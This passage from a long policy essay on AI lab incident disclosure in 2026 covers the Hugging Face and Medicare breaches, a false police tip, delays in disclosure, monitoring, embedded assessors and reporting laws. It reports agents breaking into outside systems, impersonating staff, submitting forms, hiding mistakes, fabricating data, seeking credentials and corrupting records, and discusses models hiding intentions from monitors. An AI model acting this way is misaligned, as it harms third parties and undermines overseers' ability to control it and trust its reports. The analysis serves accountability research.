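The criticism continued after these reports came out. The same day, the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also covered what OpenAI still had not disclosed.

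### The email to Australia

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched billions of past test and training runs for similar events. It found that in June an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

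In November a minister released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about what happened next. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email was five paragraphs long and ended "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the incident.

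Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the breaches on 23 September (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account after its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company again admitted it had handled the incident badly.

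The explanation is believable, since a hasty notice can be wrong. But Services Australia could have started repairing the portal in August without knowing everything about the agent. A wish for completeness also does not explain why OpenAI sent the news to a public inbox.

At Meta, the lawyers cited legal risk in their messages as a reason for changing research. No comparable evidence has emerged that fear of blame caused OpenAI's delay. OpenAI's choice to volunteer the facts to Services Australia counts somewhat against that explanation, because the agency had apparently not noticed the break-in and might never have done so. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. In the terms of the earlier calculation, it disclosed the incident when *q* looked low, although the attack on Hugging Face had made people more likely to search for other incidents.

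The Australian government was also responsible for some of the public's wait between 10 and 23 September. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the incident before they were ready.

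In November the Australian government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic announced on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. PBS reported Anthropic's defence that labs test models before release because they do not yet know what the models can do. This is a reasonable response to outcome-driven blame for running a test at all, but not to a complaint about how carefully the lab ran it. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

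Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling files for METR. These contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. METR's involvement thus helped reveal the case before METR had read the transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

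On 10 August, Rep. Casar's office sent a letter asking whether anyone had noticed strange activity in the tests before 23 July. In a follow-up letter, the office complained that Anthropic had not answered and pointed out that OpenAI had by then published a full technical report. This criticism was more about what Anthropic knew and when than about its bad luck. The office was also holding Anthropic to OpenAI's level of disclosure. A lab that publishes more than it has to can therefore make it harder for other labs to stay silent.

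The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar failure of its own on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, internet access during testing. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, alongside an independent report. The institute is a government body with no products to sell, so its disclosure is poor evidence of what a company would do.

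On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of lesser incidents, whose real-world impact it considered minimal, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The omissions therefore had a purpose besides protecting Anthropic, but they also made the report harder to check. Anthropic had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

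In one of these cases, a model was asked to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. One was from May and the other 19 were from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic had caught the first in time, it might have prevented the rest.

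### Slow to find or slow to tell

The incident in Philadelphia did no known damage but angered the police. Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip, written as if by a possible witness. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic found the submission in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

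The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) described the authorities as criticising Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. But Anthropic spent most of that time unaware of it. The police complaint itself, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), covered the delay in both detecting and reporting. Three of the cases have dates precise enough to separate the two:

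| Case | From the action to the lab noticing | From noticing to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |

On these figures, only the Medicare case involved a long delay between the lab learning of the incident and disclosing it. Anthropic was slow to find the false tip, and critics could fairly blame it for that, because a lab that sends agents to random websites ought to check what they do there. But slow detection is a different fault from concealment, and blaming a lab for it has different effects. Such blame encourages the lab to monitor new tests more closely, but may also discourage it from searching its old logs. If a lab finds an incident from last winter and reports it, many people will assume that the lab has been hiding it since then. In the earlier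 example of a lab deciding whether to test, that suspicion adds to *B*, what the lab loses by finding a fault.

### Incidents that outsiders revealed

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). How serious the delay was depends partly on when the three companies found out. If Google or the testers warned them promptly, the people who could repair the damage already knew, and the delay mainly kept other labs and the public from learning from the incident. If the companies were not warned promptly, Google's delay resembles the Medicare case.

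On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so there were few regular users to complain. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident and promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

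### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On 16 September, OpenAI published the rules and disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, made up missing data, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and put files on public websites without asking. It also describes agents that exchanged answers between training runs OpenAI meant to keep separate. None of the six incidents, as described there, involved a break-in at a named outside organisation.

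Under the new procedure, any employee can refer a suspected case to OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The case then goes on one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** publication takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases that involve outsiders.

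OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal duties or the need to let others repair a flaw can delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues disagree. Kai Chen, a research lead on the alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was disclosing incidents voluntarily because the industry had no shared standard.

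The right of referral could help prevent failures like the one in May, when one team saw something that the people in charge of security didn't know about. It is weaker than the airline programmes, in which a union and the regulator sit on the committee that reviews each report. At OpenAI, the final appeal goes to executives, who have the most to lose from bad publicity. Fried and Sabin also don't mention any promise that staff who report their own mistakes will escape discipline, which is the central promise of a just culture.

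The deadlines apply to the cases that are least likely to bring heavy blame. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-in at the Medicare portal both involved outsiders and needed long investigations, so both would probably have gone on the track with no fixed deadline. OpenAI's list of 16 September did not include the Medicare incident, although the company's security team had documented it at least five weeks earlier. OpenAI had a decent reason to withhold the details, because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before. A short notice that left out the agency's name would have been safer to publish, and the new procedure allows a first notice of that kind.

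Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has kept to its targets since then. They would need to know when an employee referred each case, which track it went on, and when OpenAI published it. The six incidents disclosed on 16 September cannot be used to judge this because they came before the procedure. The oldest took about 11 months to reach the public. Even if every published case met its target, outsiders would not see any cases that OpenAI's reviewers had decided not to disclose.

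### Two accounts of one failed test

Smaller organisations faced similar decisions. In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they posed as Epoch staff and tried to reach non-public material. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, and although they returned to the real one twice, nobody was hurt.

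The two organisations published separate accounts on the same day in November, and Neely (2026) compares them in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch gave its version and proposed that testers should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards. The difference in emphasis is unsurprising. Trajectory ran the test and had to explain how it lost control, while Epoch, whose website suffered from the test, had more reason to ask why anybody was testing agents there without its consent.

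Two accounts of an incident are harder to distort than one. Cruise could leave the dragging out of its first reports because regulators had no second account to check them against. Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch were frank because each was certain the other would publish, in other words, that *q* was 1. This is plausible, but it is Neely's inference, and he accepts that both also had reputational reasons to be open. They also had less to fear than a lab whose agents had broken into a government system, because the attempts they disclosed had harmed nobody.

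### Disclosure under criticism

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more as the criticism grew, so blame did not simply silence them. OpenAI followed its July admission with a technical report, disclosure of the six incidents and an apology to Australia. Anthropic disclosed further incidents in September and October, although the first three had already brought it hostile headlines and a letter from Congress.

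One reason may be that labs could less easily hide bad news by staying silent. In Dye's model of corporate disclosure, a company can hide bad news as long as outsiders don't know whether it has any. After July, people knew that OpenAI and Anthropic were searching their logs, and lawmakers asked what they had found. Victims and independent researchers were looking too. This raised the chance of discovery and made it harder for a lab to claim ignorance.

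Much of the anger was also about delay, which Albanese and the Philadelphia police both criticised. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said after Anthropic's October report that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Such criticism raises *c*, the extra blame for concealment, and so favours disclosure. But Albanese also called the Medicare incident itself "obviously unacceptable", and the police said that companies must stop their systems from sending false information.

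Not all the blame for the incidents themselves was outcome-driven. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts said basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Hindsight bias may have made those controls look more obvious than they were, but Chen agreed that OpenAI had lacked sufficient controls. He also said that its models had improved faster than it expected. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs in May, so it cannot attribute everything to bad luck.

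Labs also risked fairly little by admitting an incident. Fischer and Presta observe that companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when their agents break into other people's systems, and that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. We can therefore learn a good deal from these months about how labs behave when *b* consists largely of bad press and awkward hearings, but much less about what a lab would do if it faced a large damages claim. Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors could use candid reports.

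More disclosures do not necessarily mean labs became more willing to disclose. Agents may have misbehaved more often as they became more capable, and labs were also searching harder. Anthropic expanded its search from 141,000 transcripts to 481 million within weeks.

The public cases cannot show how many incidents each lab found and kept to itself, and the way they emerged is not reassuring. The victim disclosed the Hugging Face case first, the government disclosed the Medicare case, outside researchers disclosed the wiki case, and the Gemini case became public after a journalist's question. The wiki case comes closest to an independent check, because the researchers worked from the site's own history and found something that OpenAI had not disclosed. One case is not enough to estimate how often labs leave incidents undisclosed. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented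 dozens of incidents beyond the well-known cases, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, has warned against depending on labs to disclose their own incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) after the wiki incident, saying that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that a change in the law would last longer. Labs also can't disclose incidents they haven't found. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was preparing files for an outside investigator. A lab that invited no investigators and didn't review its old logs would probably have found fewer incidents, and could truthfully have reported a lower number.

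## 2026: What labs changed in testing, staffing and outside access

A lab that runs fewer tests can have fewer incidents to disclose, just as some heart surgeons improved their figures by avoiding high-risk patients. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how they test models after the incidents of summer 2026. Most of the documented changes postponed work or made it safer, and no clear case has emerged of a lab abandoning a useful safety test because it feared blame. But outsiders would struggle to spot such a case, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made staff less willing to describe one.

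### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned run was still on hold. Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had also paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each run to decide whether it could safely resume.

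OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. That policy had committed OpenAI to pause development at that level (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported the model's delay on 7 August. So OpenAI might have paused some of this work even if its agents had never left their test.

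OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which the first runs stopped right after the incident. The company had some interest in presenting the pause as foresight. It described the pause as "pacing" its development, a word safety experts had used in a public letter after the attack.

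The pause addressed a real danger. OpenAI's agents had started leaving messages for one another during training, so the risk extended beyond security tests. But the pause also protected OpenAI from a second incident within weeks of the first, which would have drawn much harsher blame. The order in which work resumed could help separate these motives. If OpenAI mainly feared embarrassment, it had little reason to hurry back to risky safety tests. But it said it was first moving safety work and alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) to its more secure systems. A list of which runs resumed, and when, would be better evidence than a stated priority.

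The pause also looks more like a delay than a retreat. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the one that was on hold in August. Anthropic had once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios reports that it rolled back this commitment in February, so the summer's incidents cannot explain that decision.

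### Closer monitoring and tests off the internet

Before July, OpenAI's automated monitors covered the runs it considered most dangerous but not the tests that led to the attack. The company now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use software tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI also says it has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

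These rules may change who gets blamed inside the company. Before July, an engineer who halted an expensive run over a false alarm might have had to justify the lost time. Now the engineer can point to an instruction to halt it. If managers respect that instruction, the rules create a modest version of a just culture.

The monitors probably make tests safer, but OpenAI's evidence overstates how well they work. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, it had already used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. A fairer trial would use incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen.

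The monitors also rely partly on a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Forlini points out that this text does not always reflect the model's actual aims, as scientists at Anthropic and elsewhere have found. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew models might learn to hide their intentions in this text and had designed its training to reduce the risk. If models learned to do so anyway, the monitors could raise fewer alerts without the models behaving any better, so a fall in alerts would be as hard to interpret as a fall in incident reports.

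OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed budget, a lab that adds monitoring can therefore run its models only about 83% (1/1.2) as much as before. This alone would reduce how much it attempts, so a fall in the number of tests would not by itself show that fear of blame was the cause.

Staffing is harder to interpret. OpenAI said it had moved people to security, safety and alignment work after the attack. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Neither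 account includes the number of tests the staff ran before and after these changes.

Anthropic made a change that outsiders could notice more easily. According to a TechCrunch headline linked by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, it was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet in October. This removes a real danger, since a model that cannot reach the Philadelphia police website cannot send the police a false tip. It also removes the chance of another angry statement from the police. Because isolating the tests does both, little can be inferred from it about Anthropic's motives.

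Anthropic's handling of the affected tests would reveal more. It could rebuild them around copies of real websites and still learn most of what it wanted to. That takes effort, and copies are imperfect. The visa applications, for example, began when a practice form failed to load. If Anthropic dropped the tests instead, it would know less about how its agents behave on the real internet, where customers use them. A list of the tests from before and after the change would show which it did.

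### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When a lab drops a test, the staff who proposed it are the most likely to know. Whether outsiders hear about it depends on what those staff are allowed to say and to whom.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

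The researchers answered with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

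OpenAI disputed this. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not specify what the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can share something for the sake of safety and still break a confidentiality rule. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to see the rule, the material and how OpenAI had handled similar breaches unrelated to safety. If it had let those pass, the researchers' explanation would be much more likely.

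OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 2026, lists retaliation as a form of misconduct and asks staff to report concerns early, including concerns about AI safety. But the policy covers internal complaints, so it gives employees no guidance on how much to tell an outside investigator.

The dismissals could discourage people who know about incidents from talking, though they are not a case of outcome-driven blame, because nobody accused the three researchers of causing an incident. The researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff and the public about the firings had made employees less willing to speak freely and disagree openly about safety. Dent (2026) also reported this warning in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

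The three knew the culture well, but they had lost their jobs, were in dispute with the company and could not see how colleagues behaved after they left. Like the warnings that followed the prosecutions of Bawa-Garba and Vaught, their claim is plausible but untested. OpenAI could test it by counting the cases employees referred for disclosure each month. However, the referral procedure began only on 16 September, about two weeks before news of the dismissals, so there are almost no earlier figures for comparison. Safety concerns reported under the January policy would give a longer record.

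### Outside assessors inside the labs

Outside testers used to see mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI models for a living and would gain from wider access, but the dates support its argument: OpenAI's agents were misbehaving in May while running on a model the company never planned to release.

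In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and said their role should include reporting incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed with a similar pledge on 12 September. The companies' later agreements differ a good deal.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Сизов reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

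OpenAI signed up four organisations, which it named on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give more of the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | A notable limit |
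|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitors | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
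| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The limit on Transluce is serious because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in another internal model, it could not publish them. It would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors would know. Transluce takes no payment, and it will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

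Critics objected most to the rules on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may talk to people OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

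Unlike pilots who report to NASA, OpenAI's staff cannot count on anonymity, because their employer approves the contacts and learns when someone else comes forward. An employee who knows why Korbak says he lost his job might well decide not to come forward. But explicit approval could protect the staff who have it, because OpenAI would struggle to discipline them for a conversation it had authorised.

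### What the labs can delay or remove

In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if the finding is that managers ignored a warning, it does little to protect anyone except the company. An agreement could set different waiting periods for the two kinds of finding.

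Redactions raise a similar problem. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says it was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss.

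NPR reports that those conclusions added to concern about AI systems building more powerful ones, and that some people called for new regulation. Since Anthropic let METR publish conclusions that made for bad publicity, competition is a more believable motive for the redactions than fear of blame. But readers cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. Someone bound by confidentiality could compare the full and published versions and record whether each deleted passage would have helped a rival, embarrassed Anthropic, or both.

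Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule will be hard to enforce because embarrassing facts about a training run are usually also confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions is therefore a more useful safeguard.

A deeper objection is that assessors can do this work only with a lab's permission. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges wrote this before the October agreement, but the agreement did not give METR a regulator's powers. Money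 is probably a smaller source of pressure, since METR can do without a lab's fees. It said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly to investigate incidents.

Even so, assessors inside a lab raise *q*, the chance that outsiders learn of a hidden incident, so hiding one becomes riskier for the lab. Some tests may also become less attractive, since an outsider is more likely to see them fail.

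### How to count experiments that nobody ran

Nobody appears to have measured how many safety experiments labs have dropped for fear of blame, though some of the necessary records exist. OpenAI reviewed its paused research runs one by one to decide whether each could resume, and its notes could show which never did and why. Its Safety and Security Committee may have similar records about releases. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter of that committee testified that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, but details of when and why are lacking.

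A proper study would start with every written proposal for a safety test at several labs, from perhaps the six months before and after July 2026. Reviewers would rate how dangerous each test would be to outsiders, how much the lab could learn from it and how bad it would look if it went wrong. They should not know which tests went ahead or how they ended, because knowing might give them the same outcome bias as Caplan's anaesthesiologists.

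The researchers could then match tests that were equally dangerous and equally useful, but differed in how likely the public was to hear of a failure. Let *V* be the share of publicly visible tests that labs dropped and *P* the share of private ones. The estimated effect of blame is

(*V* after − *V* before) − (*P* after − *P* before).

Suppose labs dropped 10% of both visible and private tests before July, and afterwards dropped 30% of the visible tests and 18% of the private ones. The estimate is the 20-point rise among visible tests minus the 8-point rise among private tests, or 12 percentage points. The 8-point rise would reflect pressures that affected both kinds, such as the cost of monitoring. Dranove and colleagues used heart attack patients as a comparison group in much the same way.

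The method would give misleading results if visible tests had become harder to run for some other reason. For example, a lab that isolates tests on live websites has to build copies of the sites first. The researchers would need to compare tests in similar settings, which might leave them with few pairs. They would also need to exclude tests dropped for being too dangerous.

Written proposals would still miss the tests that engineers thought of but never suggested. To estimate those, researchers could give staff at several labs the same plan for a useful test with a 1% risk of harm to outsiders. Everyone would read that another lab had run a similar test with the same precautions and caused an accident. Half would read that critics condemned that lab for the damage, and the other half that critics examined its precautions and found them reasonable. The danger would be the same for both groups,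 so if fewer people in the first group would propose the test, the difference would measure the effect of expected blame. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, so this experiment would work best alongside the records.

Labs are unlikely to give such records to people they don't know. METR's team at Anthropic may be the best placed to ask for them, because it works alongside the people who plan the tests and Anthropic cannot veto its report. OpenAI's assessors have agreed to study particular models, monitors and tests, so they would need to ask for the proposals that were never carried out.

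## 2025 and 2026: Reporting laws, threats of enforcement and offers of protection

Anthropic invited METR's staff in and could withdraw the invitation, but a lab has less choice under a reporting law. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for developers of the most powerful AI models, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty. But as Fischer and Presta noted in late November 2026, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

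Governments can encourage disclosure by punishing companies that don't report incidents, which raises *c*, or by protecting those that do, which lowers *b*. So far they have mostly threatened labs that don't report. In the autumn of 2026 the US government also began to offer protection, but mainly to companies that suffer cyberattacks, not to labs whose agents carry them out.

### What labs must report, and how fast

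Fischer and Presta compare the four laws, which differ more in their deadlines than in how much they cover:

| Law | What a lab must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
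| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets more exact deadlines. A lab that follows it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

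Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
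- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the item on deception can apply when nobody has been harmed. Lab B would probably not have had to report the destruction of strangers' records unless the loss was enormous or somebody was hurt. If the same model had broken into a hospital's system and a patient had died, Lab B would have had to report it, even though its precautions and the model's behaviour might have been the same. American crash reporting for driverless cars has the same weakness.

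Under California's SB 53, labs report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The office is due to publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027. Denmark's aviation law also keeps reports confidential, but it offers immunity as well, which SB 53 does not. A lab that reports an incident in California may avoid bad headlines for a while but can still be sued over the incident.

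### How large a penalty would have to be

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the earlier formula for disclosure, *c* > *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*, these differences could affect whether a lab discloses. Suppose blame for an incident would cost a lab $10 million and outsiders would discover one in four hidden incidents. Disclosure is then cheaper only if being caught concealing an incident would cost the lab more than $30 million extra. California's fine supplies at most $1 million of that, so public anger at a cover-up would have to supply the rest, as it largely did for Cruise. In Europe, the maximum fine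 for a lab with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, which is enough by itself if the lab believes the EU would impose anything close to it.

The laws also do little about slow detection. California's deadline runs from when the lab discovers the incident. If the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal had met California's definition, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state by 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it told the Australian agency. But Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and no reporting deadline would have started until then. A lab that rarely checks its logs could therefore meet every deadline. A strict deadline might even discourage a lab from checking old logs, because each discovery creates a duty to report and a date from which critics can measure the delay.

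### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Judging by the state's definition, this was probably because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

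The item on deception is a closer fit. METR found that some of the agents had managed to make small parts of the record inaccurate, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But officials could have required a report on that basis only if they concluded that the agents' conduct materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and a lab that makes the first assessment has an obvious reason to conclude that the risk did not materially increase.

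Fischer and Presta think none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the state definitions. New York and Illinois will therefore give labs less time to report the same very small class of events. If the incidents of 2026 are typical, the states could receive almost no reports while agents regularly break into other people's systems. We would learn very little about whether labs are careful or candid from a low number in California's first annual summary.

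GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Whether a lab had to report an incident would then depend much less on luck. The extended requirement would also have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in May, when agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another.

The practical objection to a broad duty is that it could produce too many reports. If a law had required Anthropic to report every transcript that looked relevant in its search of its logs, the company would have sent the government 9.2 million reports, about 70 times the number NASA now receives from American aviation each year. Staff might also stop taking reports seriously, as some hospital staff did when harmful events were frequent. A law could limit the problem by requiring prompt reports of serious near misses and periodic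 totals for the rest.

### The EU inquiry into OpenAI

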